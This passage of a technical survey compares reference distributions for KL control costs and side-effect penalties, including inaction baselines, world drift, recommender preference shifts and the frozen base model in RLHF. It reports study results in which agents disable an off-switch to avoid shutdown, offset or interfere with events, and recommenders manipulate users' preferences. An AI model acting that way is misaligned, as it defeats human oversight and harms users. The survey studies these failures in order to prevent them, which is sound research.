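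A non-uniform reference is equivalent to a uniform one over smaller pieces. For example, a reference of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 over three options is equivalent to a uniform reference over six equal pieces, where the first option has one piece, the second has three and the third has two. Listing an option three times under a uniform reference therefore makes the reference over the distinct options non-uniform, whether or not the designer intends it.

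The remedy requires someone to decide which options count as the same. Ten templates with identical effects are easy to group. Refunds of £10.00 and £10.01 are nearly the same, and a refund with an apology may or may not count as a different option from one without. Each decision changes the reference probability of a refund.

### When the list hardly matters

The same reference can be harmless if the stakes are high enough. The random walk that Todorov used to find shortest paths is an example. It gives every exit from a point the same probability, and every step before the destination has a state cost of ρ. If s(i) is the length of the shortest path from i, then

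s(i) = lim v(i)/ρ as ρ → ∞.

Under a uniform reference, the control cost of picking one exit is at most ln d, where d is the largest number of exits at any point. If each step also costs ρ and the shortest path has s steps, following that path costs at most s(ρ + ln d). The optimal total cost v therefore satisfies s ≤ v/ρ ≤ s(1 + ln d/ρ). In Todorov's example on a small grid, the farthest square is 14 steps from the destination. With ρ at 50 and at most nine exits per square, v/ρ for that square exceeds 14 by at most 0.62, so rounding down gives the exact distance. With ρ at 1, v/ρ was 31, though the values across the grid were close to a constant multiple of the correct ones.

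When state costs are low, the number of exits at each junction can affect which route the agent takes more often. Suppose one route takes five steps through junctions with four exits each, and another takes seven steps through junctions with two. The first has a control cost of 6.93 nats and the second 4.85. If the state cost per step, ρ, is below 1.04, the agent takes the longer route more often because it passes fewer side streets. When ρ is large, the agent nearly always takes the shorter route.

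Likewise, listing an action k times is equivalent to adding β ln k to its reward, which has little effect when the options' rewards differ by much more than that. But the control cost as a whole then has little effect on the choice too. To restrain an agent with a faulty reward, the control cost must outweigh differences in reward, and then how the actions are listed strongly affects the choice.

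### Unattended systems do not act at random

A uniform reference is also a poor description of what happens without the agent. When a player walks away from a video game, their character usually stands still, whereas a uniform reference corresponds to pressing buttons at random. Suppose the game reads the controller ten times a second and there are 16 possible combinations of buttons. With a uniform reference, standing still for a minute has a control cost of 600 × ln 16, or about 1,660 nats, while pressing buttons at random has a control cost of zero.

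A uniform reference is only odd in a game, but on a computer, random commands could delete files or send half-written messages, and a car with random steering would soon leave the road. The SAC paper warns of a milder danger for the walking robot, since an untrained policy can lose its balance and enough falls will damage the robot. Raising β normally makes an agent more cautious because it brings the agent closer to behaviour the designer trusts, but with a uniform reference it makes the car's steering more random.

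## Inaction as the reference

When left alone, most machines stop or continue what they were doing, so inaction is an obvious alternative to the uniform reference. It charges the agent for everything except leaving the world alone. Research on *side effects* relies heavily on this reference. A side effect is damage that an agent does on the way to its goal, as when a robot breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room.

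"Doing nothing" has at least four meanings. It could mean that the agent takes a no-op (an action the designer labels as doing nothing) at this step only, that it has taken only no-ops since deployment, that someone switches it off, or that nobody built it. The table compares these four meanings for a self-driving car that has reached the motorway and for a software agent that has copied half of a company's records into a new database.

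| Meaning of inaction | Car on a motorway | Half-finished migration |
|---|---|---|
| No-op at this step | The wheel and pedals stay as they are, and the car leaves its lane at the next bend | Neither database is complete, and the agent's lock still keeps other programs out |
| No-ops since deployment | The car is still parked at home | The old database works as before |
| Agent switched off | A backup system may brake the car | The database may release the lock and undo the last batch |
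| Agent never built | A person is driving | An engineer is doing the migration by hand |

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. That is reasonable in a simple simulation, but not where other systems react to the shutdown. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compares the world with one in which the AI never came on. To give that event a real probability, it suggests sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

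An idle agent can leave people much worse off than no agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the two cases by giving the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those of any action. In their example, the state of the world is a position on a grid. Without the agent, human activity moves the state towards the position people like best on 80% of steps. With the agent, only the agent's actions move the state, and one of those actions is to stay put. By their figures, a world without the agent is worth 7.8, but an agent that always stayed put would achieve only 4.1, because it would halt the progress people were making.

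### Interference and offsetting

Most work on side effects doesn't use KL divergence. At each step the agent receives its reward minus β times a *deviation*, a measure of how far the current state is from a *baseline* state. Researchers have mainly studied three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken no-ops since the start.
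- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise version of the inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They argue that each baseline makes a different assumption about why the world suits human purposes: that it was in good order at the start, that its own processes put it in order, or that people and processes keep readjusting it in response to what the agent does.

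Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small gridworlds. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Knocking it off is *interference*, which means preventing a change that would have happened without the agent. In the Vase environment, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The danger here is *offsetting*, where the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break.

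Each baseline was combined with three measures of deviation. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* is the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. *Attainable utility* is the change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Some versions discount distant states, and some count gains in ability as well as losses.

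| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference, except with unreachability | No offsetting |
| Inaction | No interference | Offsetting with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

The penalties caused these failures. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, while the agents that interfered or offset scored 0. A smaller β would not have helped with the vase. Once the agent has collected its reward, it has no reason to accept the penalty for an intact vase, so even a tiny β makes it worthwhile to put the vase back.

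The exceptions are weak evidence for the baselines concerned. Unreachability avoided interference in Sushi only because the agent could never restore the starting state, which kept the penalty at its maximum whatever the agent did. Two undiscounted measures avoided offsetting because they ignore reversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset.

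Interference also appeared in a larger test, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules and "spawners" create new cells at random. Agents with a starting-state penalty tended to destroy the spawners rather than let new patterns grow.

### Is offsetting sometimes wanted?

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tower, the vase is already falling at the next step, so its breaking is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates a run of no-ops after the agent's action and another after a no-op, then compares the two futures.

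Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. After one no-op, the agent can still disable the switch, so a one-step comparison gives disabling it a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at their discount factor. The penalty also depends on whether the measure counts gains. Staying on increases what the agent can do, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise it. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains.

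Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction does not give the agent a reason to undo its actions before they cause harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. (If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door incurs a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break.) In the inaction baseline, the agent never left home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

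That paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. In the conveyor-belt task, the designer would reward the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for removing it from the belt.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore the damage that comes with the completed task. Many tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper proposes using a causal model instead, under which the agent should not undo the consequences of its goal but may undo anything else. This would protect the vase from the belt and still let the agent close the door,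 but it requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that timing also matters. Closing a door a minute after opening it is harmless, but reversing a change from years ago could wreck plans people have since built on it. They consider comparing with inaction over a limited period, which would permit offsetting within that period but miss any later harm.

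Krakovna's and Lindner's groups both accept that offsetting is good when it removes a by-product of the task and bad when it removes the task's purpose. None of the three baselines contains that information, so the designer has to supply it through the reward or a causal model. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because that baseline penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

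### When inaction is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues make two further arguments against inaction baselines. The first is that a baseline should be a safe policy, since the penalty draws the agent towards it, but inaction is often unsafe in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving. A stronger penalty can therefore make the agent more dangerous. Stepwise inaction is especially prone to this problem because its baseline is the agent letting go of the wheel wherever the car happens to be. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

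Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reject the first premise. Their baseline represents what happens by default, safe or not, and they do not hold the agent responsible for bad outcomes it did not cause. This is a sensible way to assign blame for a storm, but it is less convincing when the agent is driving a car that crashes because the agent stopped steering. Their earlier paper notes another problem with such a default. On a winding road, a no-op always ends in a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

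Newer methods also depend on the baseline being safe. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalises language-model agents for departing from a baseline action, such as a no-op, and raises the penalty's weight after harmful outcomes. With enough weight the agent always takes the baseline action, so the method's limit on the rate of harm holds only if that action is safe.

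Lindner and colleagues' second argument concerns chaotic environments and has four steps:

1. In a chaotic environment, a small difference now leads to a very different state later.
2. The baseline is one particular course of events, the one that follows from inaction.
3. Almost anything the agent does, even moving about, therefore takes the world far from the baseline and incurs a large penalty.
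4. If β is large, the agent does nothing. If β is small enough to let it act, the penalty no longer separates serious harm from ordinary chaotic change, and harm can slip through.

They add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. The problem does not matter much if the environment is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, since a designer would want to discourage those anyway. Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat, but an agent that ignores individual raindrops may still change whether it rains.

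The argument depends most on step 2, because a designer can compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which changes the voter's choice of candidate and swings a close election. The effect is enormous, but nobody could have predicted it. Judged beforehand, each candidate's chance of winning was about the same with or without the AI, so comparing probabilities would give the AI's choice of food a low penalty. Lindner and colleagues recommend this comparison, though they knew of no penalty that used it.

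Comparing probabilities creates another problem, because it can miss damage the agent does itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a person enters a room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. An agent could block the person every time and break the vase itself a random 10% of the time. The vase would break as often as before, so the comparison would not penalise the agent. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's actions with inaction under the same chance events, but they do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

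### What changes with a KL cost

KL divergence has an advantage under Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 definition of interference. By that definition, a penalty creates an incentive to interfere if, when there is no task to do, some other policy does better than the baseline policy. A KL penalty can never do this relative to its own reference, because following the reference incurs zero penalty and no policy can incur less.

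A KL penalty on the states an agent visits can encourage offsetting. After the agent takes a vase off the belt, it keeps incurring the penalty as long as the vase is intact but would be broken under the reference dynamics, so it has a reason to put the vase back. A KL penalty on actions doesn't give it this reason, because standing still then incurs no penalty, as with stepwise inaction.

The main difficulty is that a reference that always takes the no-op rules out every other action. Similarly, Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence because a world in which the AI is on has zero probability given that the AI is off.

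The usual fix is to give the other actions a small probability, but the charge then limits how much the agent does without limiting the damage each action does. Suppose the migration agent's reference takes the no-op 99% of the time and divides the other 1% equally among 1,000 commands. The charge for choosing any one command with certainty is 11.5 nats, whether the command reads a line of a log or deletes the whole database. A careful migration of 200 commands is charged about 2,300 nats. If the reward is large enough to make the migration worthwhile, the charge for deleting the database is only 0.5% of what the agent already accepts.

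SafeLife scores side effects by comparing distributions of outcomes with and without the agent. At the end of an episode, it lets the game run for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains each type of cell. It does the same for a copy of the game in which the agent never acted. It then calculates the *earth-mover distance*, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other. Shifting a cell by one square counts as 0.20, and no shift counts as more than 1. Even without interference, random patterns produce a distance of about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only to test agents, because agents trained on it could learn to fit the test.

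Comparing distributions alone would reduce a KL penalty only where the world is noisy. Around a spawner, many arrangements of cells can occur without the agent, so the penalty for a disturbance may be small. But if a block of cells would never move without the agent, shifting it by one square creates an outcome with zero probability under inaction, and the KL penalty is infinite. The earth-mover distance stays small because it accounts for how far the cells moved.

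Another option is to add noise to the reference. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a device that sends a random message whenever the AI is off, so that every message is possible without the AI. If the device picks one of 1,000 stocks at random, an AI that always recommends the best one would incur a KL penalty of 6.9 nats. Their own penalty excludes the message and covers only the AI's other effects, so a harmful message would still get through.

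### Silence, refusal and handing back

A software agent has no obvious equivalent of standing still. Naiff and Goel suggest that a program could do nothing by outputting an empty string. If the migration agent goes silent halfway through, the lock stays in place and nobody is told. If it refuses, someone at least finds out, and refusing before the work begins leaves the old database intact. Handing the task back works well if an engineer is available, but at three in the morning it may have the same effect as silence. Developers often intervene from outside the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block an agent's calls to other programs, including calls whose effects are hard to reverse. But blocking a call halfway through a migration also forces the agent to do nothing at that step.

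The outcome of inaction also depends on what other people have already set in motion. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who could put down a badly injured deer. In one version the friend waits for an instruction, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless someone objects. Doing nothing leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues put 218 such pairs of questions to eight language models and counted how often each model recommended inaction in both versions. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. They had picked morally contested cases, which produced higher rates than a random selection. In all three model families where they tested two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate.

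An inaction reference would create the same inconsistency in an agent with stable preferences. If the reference gives inaction a 90% probability and the agent values one outcome β more than the other, the agent brings about its preferred outcome 96% of the time when inaction leads to that outcome, but 23% of the time when the agent has to act to get it.

A designer can also choose a different no-op for each situation. Overman and Bayati allow the baseline action to vary with the state, and suggest choosing the action with the least known harm where a plain no-op is unsuitable. For the migration, the baseline might be to refuse before the work starts and, once it has started, to finish the current batch, release the lock and alert an engineer. This is much safer than silence, but someone has to design and test it for each task.

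## The world's own drift as the reference

*World drift* is all the change that would occur without the agent, including change made by other people and systems. Traffic would still move, prices would rise, people would change their minds and fires would spread. A designer who uses drift as the reference penalizes the agent for diverting events from the course they would otherwise take.

A no-op is an action the designer chooses, whereas drift is a property of the world that someone has to estimate and can get wrong. Simulating an idle agent doesn't always reveal the drift, because an idle agent can still get in the way, as in Marklund and colleagues' grid.

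*Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014) gives two examples, and the reference is easier to check in the first. There, the reference is how a prosthetic device moves when its user isn't controlling it, which an engineer can measure. In the second, a tracker follows moving targets around a network, and the reference is a guess about how the targets move. A tracker that follows a bad guess has no control cost but may be far from the targets.

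### The cost of a push

Let x be some quantity that the agent can influence, such as a temperature. Without the agent, x changes by d on average at each step, plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The agent adds a push u, so the next state is

x + d + u + noise.

The reference is a bell curve centred on x + d, and the agent's distribution is the same curve centred on x + d + u. For any outcome y, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

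[ (y − x − d)² − (y − x − d − u)² ] / 2σ².

Over the agent's outcomes, the first square averages u² + σ² and the second averages σ². The difference is u², so

KL(agent||drift) = u²/2σ².

The charge for a push of 2 is 2 nats if σ is 1, and 200 nats if σ is 0.1. The same push is therefore charged less in a more volatile system, whatever is at stake. Suppose a patient's blood pressure normally varies by about 10 units from hour to hour, while the temperature of a storeroom varies by a tenth of a degree. The charge is 0.5 nats for lowering the patient's blood pressure by 10 units, and 50 nats for warming the storeroom by one degree. *Path integral formulation of stochastic optimal control with generalized costs* (2014) notes the same effect in path-integral control.

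Splitting a large push into many small ones also lowers the penalty. At σ = 0.1, a hundred pushes of 0.02 move the system as far as one push of 2, but their total penalty is 2 nats instead of 200.

The drift d doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent is penalized only for changing the existing trend. Suppose a fire spreads by 5 hectares an hour on average, with σ equal to 1 hectare.

| What the agent does | Average spread per hour | Cost per hour (nats) |
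|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Speeds the fire up slightly | 6 | 0.5 |
| Slows the fire slightly | 4 | 0.5 |
| Stops the fire from spreading | 0 | 12.5 |

An agent that wants 20 more hectares to burn over the next four hours is charged nothing, while one that wants none to burn is charged 50 nats. Because drift references charge an agent for changing what would happen without it, they discourage firefighting as well as interference such as knocking a sushi dish off its conveyor belt.

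A reward for saving land helps, but the noise then determines how much the agent slows the fire. Tilting a bell curve by a reward of w per unit shifts its centre by wσ²/β without changing its width. If each burnt hectare lowers the agent's reward by 1, and β and σ are both 1, the agent reduces the fire's average spread by 1 hectare an hour, from 5 to 4. If the fire were more erratic, with σ equal to 2, the agent would reduce it by 4 hectares an hour, even though both fires burn the same amount of land on average when left alone.

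### When the recorded drift is wrong

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the true drift is 0.5 per step, but the designer has recorded the drift as 0. The cost becomes (u + 0.5)²/2σ², because it includes the drift as well as the agent's own push.

| Push | Cost with the recorded drift (nats) | Cost with the true drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (leave the world alone) | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 (cancel the drift) | 0 | 0.5 |
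| +0.5 (double the drift) | 2 | 0.5 |

If the reference records a drift of zero, an agent is charged 0.5 nats per step for doing nothing, or 50 over a hundred steps, and nothing for holding the world still. An agent with no task would therefore cancel the drift. This reference amounts to using the starting state as the baseline, which, as Wainwright and Eckersley point out, counts all natural change as a side effect.

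Errors in the noise level also distort the penalty. If the designer has the right drift but records σ as 0.25 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the data came from a calm period, the agent is penalized 0.81 nats per step for doing nothing. This gives it a reason to make the system less variable if it can.

These figures assume that the designer computes the penalty by comparing distributions of next states. Control engineers often penalize the control signal u directly instead. Doing nothing then incurs no penalty, even if they have recorded the wrong drift, but the agent still plans with that drift and so doesn't end up where it meant to go.

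### Where estimates of drift come from

The simplest source for this reference is a log of what happened before the agent arrived. The log goes out of date as the world changes, and it may also contain the influence of earlier agents. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, raise the second problem for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a website shows each user. By the time a new recommender takes over, earlier ones may already have pushed some users' tastes to extremes. A forecast that starts from those tastes treats the earlier influence as part of the user.

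A designer can instead keep the agent out of some regions, or away from some users, and watch what happens there. This keeps the estimate current, but the agent's effects can spill over. If a routing system clears traffic from one district by sending it to the next, traffic in the second district is no longer what it would be without the system. A user without a recommender still hears from friends who have one. The regions without the agent may also have differed from the others from the start, and the comparison ends once the agent is in use everywhere.

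Simulators avoid spillover because the designer can run the same world with and without the agent. In SafeLife the rules of the game are known, so the simulation is exact. But Wainwright and Eckersley take their 1,000 samples of the no-agent future from a single long run. This works because patterns in the game settle down or regrow in far fewer than 1,000 steps, so one run passes through most of the possibilities. It wouldn't work for a forest fire, because burnt trees don't grow back within the run, so each run covers only one way the fire could have gone. Outside a game, designers also have to fit the simulator to data, which brings back the problems with logs.

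Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, prefer to simulate a trusted policy and record how the relevant part of the world changes under it. Where nobody can simulate the whole system, they suggest using a rule for how that part usually changes, or assuming that it stays the same. That assumption is reasonable only for things that change little.

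Sometimes the designer knows only part of the dynamics. A carmaker knows how a car responds to its own accelerator but not what other drivers will do. Nishi and colleagues use this division to learn how to merge onto a motorway without trying out risky manoeuvres. Their real-world data came from 45 minutes of traffic filmed around the evening rush hour, which included 637 merges. From each recorded change in the traffic, they subtracted the part caused by the merging car's own acceleration and treated the rest as passive dynamics. A controller trained on this data merged successfully in 93% of tests on held-out recordings.

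The subtraction removes the merging driver's direct effect on the car's motion, but not other drivers' reactions. If the driver behind braked to make room, the braking stays in the data as drift. The tests were similarly limited because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't respond to the new controller. A controller could therefore use a gap that someone had opened for the original driver. Rush-hour data may also be a poor guide to driving on a Sunday morning.

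### Planning for an error in the drift

Instead of trusting one estimate, a controller can prepare for a range of drifts around it. Park, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Path Integral Control*, do this for a robot that faces an unknown steady disturbance, such as a constant push to one side. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the drift by averaging the recorded disturbances.
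2. Consider every disturbance process whose KL divergence from the estimated one is at most γ.
3. Choose the controls with the lowest expected cost under the worst of these processes.

With noise of unit variance, the KL divergence between the true and estimated processes over a run of length T is T/2 times the squared error in the drift. The penalty for a push u has the same form, with u in place of the error. An error of 0.5 over a run of length 10 gives 1.25 nats, so a controller with γ of at least 1.25 allows for it.

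Searching through every process in this range would be impractical, but Park and colleagues show that the worst case for a given set of controls equals

min over θ > 0 of [ γθ + θ ln E[exp(J/θ)] ],

where J is the total cost of a run and the average is over the estimated process. The worst process is the estimated one tilted towards expensive runs, with θ in the role that β plays for an agent. The exponential gives bad runs extra weight, so the robust controller avoids risks that an ordinary one would take.

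The range can shrink as data accumulate. With N recorded runs and p-dimensional noise, the range includes the true process with probability at least 1 − ε if γ is set to (√p/N) ln(2p/ε). For two-dimensional noise and 95% confidence, γ is 0.62 nats after ten runs and 0.062 after a hundred.

Park and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting a square obstacle or the outer walls. One robot controlled its acceleration in two directions. The other, like a unicycle, could only move forward and turn. Each run began with a drift estimate from a single observation, and the controller updated the estimate at every step. The ordinary controller used the same estimates without allowing for error. Each controller ran 100 times on each robot.

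| Robot | Controller | Reached the target | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Ordinary | 66% | 21.30 | 12.63 |
| Acceleration | Robust | 96% | 8.04 | 2.25 |
| Unicycle | Ordinary | 19% | 25.89 | 11.13 |
| Unicycle | Robust | 78% | 16.94 | 6.17 |

The robust controller was safer and, in successful runs, faster. The improvement is large, but starting from one observation severely disadvantages a controller that treats its estimate as correct. The experiment also set γ to 1 divided by the number of observations, which is too small for the theorem to guarantee anything with two-dimensional noise. The results therefore show that some caution helps, but they don't test the guarantee.

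The guarantee also assumes that the records come from the process the robot will face, and that its drift is constant. Collecting more out-of-date records makes matters worse, because γ shrinks around the wrong drift. The method does not correct the reference in a cost on next states, because it penalizes the control signal and its allowance for error affects only the robot's plan. If a designer has recorded the drift as zero and compares next states, the cost will still penalize the agent for leaving the world alone.

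### Natural preference shifts

Drift is harder to define for a person's tastes. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users like, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll et al. (2022) propose penalising such changes by comparing them with *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would have happened without the recommender's influence.

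Ideally, the reference would be how preferences change in someone who could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who receives random recommendations, which at least removes any strategy on the recommender's part.

They estimate the shifts from ordinary logs, which record what each user saw and chose but not what the user preferred. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. An assumed rule for how people choose, given their preferences, turns this into a prediction of the next choice, and training improves the prediction. The method tries to undo the influence of earlier recommenders by estimating how a particular user would have changed under random recommendations. A second network infers the user's initial preferences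 from later behaviour, and a third simulates the user forward from there.

For each item that a user chooses, the penalty is the item's value under the user's actual preferences minus its value under the natural ones, rather than a KL divergence. The recommender is therefore penalised for changing people so that they enjoy things they would not otherwise have enjoyed. A second penalty is calculated the same way, but with the user's initial preferences in place of the natural ones. With a weight of one third on each penalty, the recommender in effect maximises the unweighted sum of the values under the actual, natural and initial preferences.

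Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users whose preferences lay in either of two parts of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Without a penalty, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for long-term engagement drove users into one of these parts, while under random recommendations most users drifted towards the other. A short-sighted recommender, trained only for immediate engagement, did the same as the RL recommender to a lesser degree. The table gives the total value of the items chosen, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

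| Value of chosen items under | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term RL, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalties reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, but users chose items they would also have liked under their initial or natural preferences. The unpenalised recommender had led them to items with negative value under both. The penalised recommender's higher sum isn't independent evidence of success, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The experiment applied both penalties together, so it doesn't show how much the natural shifts contributed.

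These recommenders learned from the simulated users directly. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommender on their learned model of users instead, it did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. This is encouraging for real platforms, which can't observe preferences. However, the user model's training data was unusually helpful, because about 40% of the logged recommendations were exactly what the random recommender would have shown. A real platform's logs come mostly from systems designed to hold people's attention, so they contain far less evidence about how users behave without that influence.

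A random recommender is also an imperfect substitute for no recommender. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a platform on which people became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as political beliefs are. Their method trains the recommender as if preferences would follow their natural course whatever it showed, so it gains nothing by changing them, but the method doesn't penalize changes to delicate things. It slowed the change in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it, because accurate recommendations show people more of what they already like.

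### Natural change need not be good

Even if we could estimate natural change perfectly, we would still have to decide whether it deserves protection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people's preferences may not develop well when left alone. An assistant that must keep to their natural development can't help people develop better ones. This matters most for tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change.

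Judging an assistant by natural preferences can also encourage manipulation. The 2024 paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but, left to himself, never becomes one, and he would hate it if he did. His natural preferences still favour being a poet, so an assistant that serves them would push him to become one and keep him one, however unhappy he was.

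A penalty on changing Derek's preferences would discourage that push. The strictest form forbids the assistant from altering the natural course of anyone's preferences. Under this rule, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' 2024 examples. A KL penalty is less strict, because a large enough reward can justify some influence, but it penalizes good and bad influence alike. If someone's friends are drawing them into conspiracy theories, that is part of the drift, so a recommender incurs no penalty for letting it continue but is penalized for every change of mind it causes by showing the person better evidence.

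The 2024 paper instead proposes allowing influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. The recommender could then help someone out of a conspiracy theory only if the person's conspiracy-minded self would also approve. In the paper's example, that self prefers the conspiracy content, so inaction is again the only policy allowed.

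## A base model as the reference

The developers of a language model keep a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning and use that copy as the reference. The copy can supply the probability of any text, so they don't have to estimate the reference, as they would if it were the world's drift. They reward the new model for good answers and penalize it for writing text that the frozen copy would be unlikely to write.

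According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most training of this kind still used such a penalty as of 2026. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The reference is usually an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to imitate demonstrations of helpful answers. The charge takes four steps:

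1. The model in training writes an answer.
2. Both models compute the probability of each token in it, given the tokens before.
3. At each token, a program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the new model's, and it adds up the differences.
4. The program multiplies the sum by β and subtracts the result from the reward.

If the new model gives an answer a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ and the reference gives it e⁻⁵², the difference in log probability is 12 nats, and multiplying it by a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.6. The difference can be negative for a single answer, but its average over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

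### Reasons for staying close

One reason for the penalty is to keep the model's text fluent. Lambert describes models that began repeating themselves, switching languages or filling their answers with special characters during training. The reference gives such text a very low probability, so producing it incurs a large penalty.

Another reason is that the reward model is reliable only on familiar text. It was trained on people's ratings of ordinary answers, and nobody has checked its scores for very different ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider this the main purpose of the penalty. They cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance on the true objective started to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

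The penalty may also help a model keep its earlier abilities. Lambert reports a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence between the original and trained models predicted how much the trained model had forgotten (R² = 0.96). They also found that even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which may be why some developers can omit it.

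The penalty preserves a model's fluency better than its aims. Every token of gibberish is improbable under the base model, so the penalty keeps growing. A misleading argument in good prose may depart from the base model only at the few tokens that set its direction. The later tokens are probable given those few, so the total penalty can stay small.

### The penalty that the software applies

There are too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of doing this don't optimize the stated objective. It compares the plain log-ratio from the steps above with a less noisy estimate that adds the term π₀/π − 1, which averages zero. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces by following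 its slope.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Correct slope on average? | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Plain log-ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| With the extra term | Reward | No | Collapse |
| With the extra term | Loss | No | Stable |

The loss is flawed because the program differentiates the estimate without accounting for how changing the model also changes which answers the model writes. With the plain log-ratio, the resulting slope averages zero, so the penalty adds noise and has no systematic effect.

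The last row is the version popularized by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this version, the average slope at each token is that of KL(reference||agent), whereas a control cost uses KL(agent||reference). The two can differ greatly for actions the reference rarely takes. If the reference takes an action once in a million times and the agent takes it half the time, KL(agent||reference) is 6.21 nats, but KL(reference||agent) is only 0.69. A designer who relies on the penalty to keep rare behaviour rare may get much less protection than the formula in the paper suggests.

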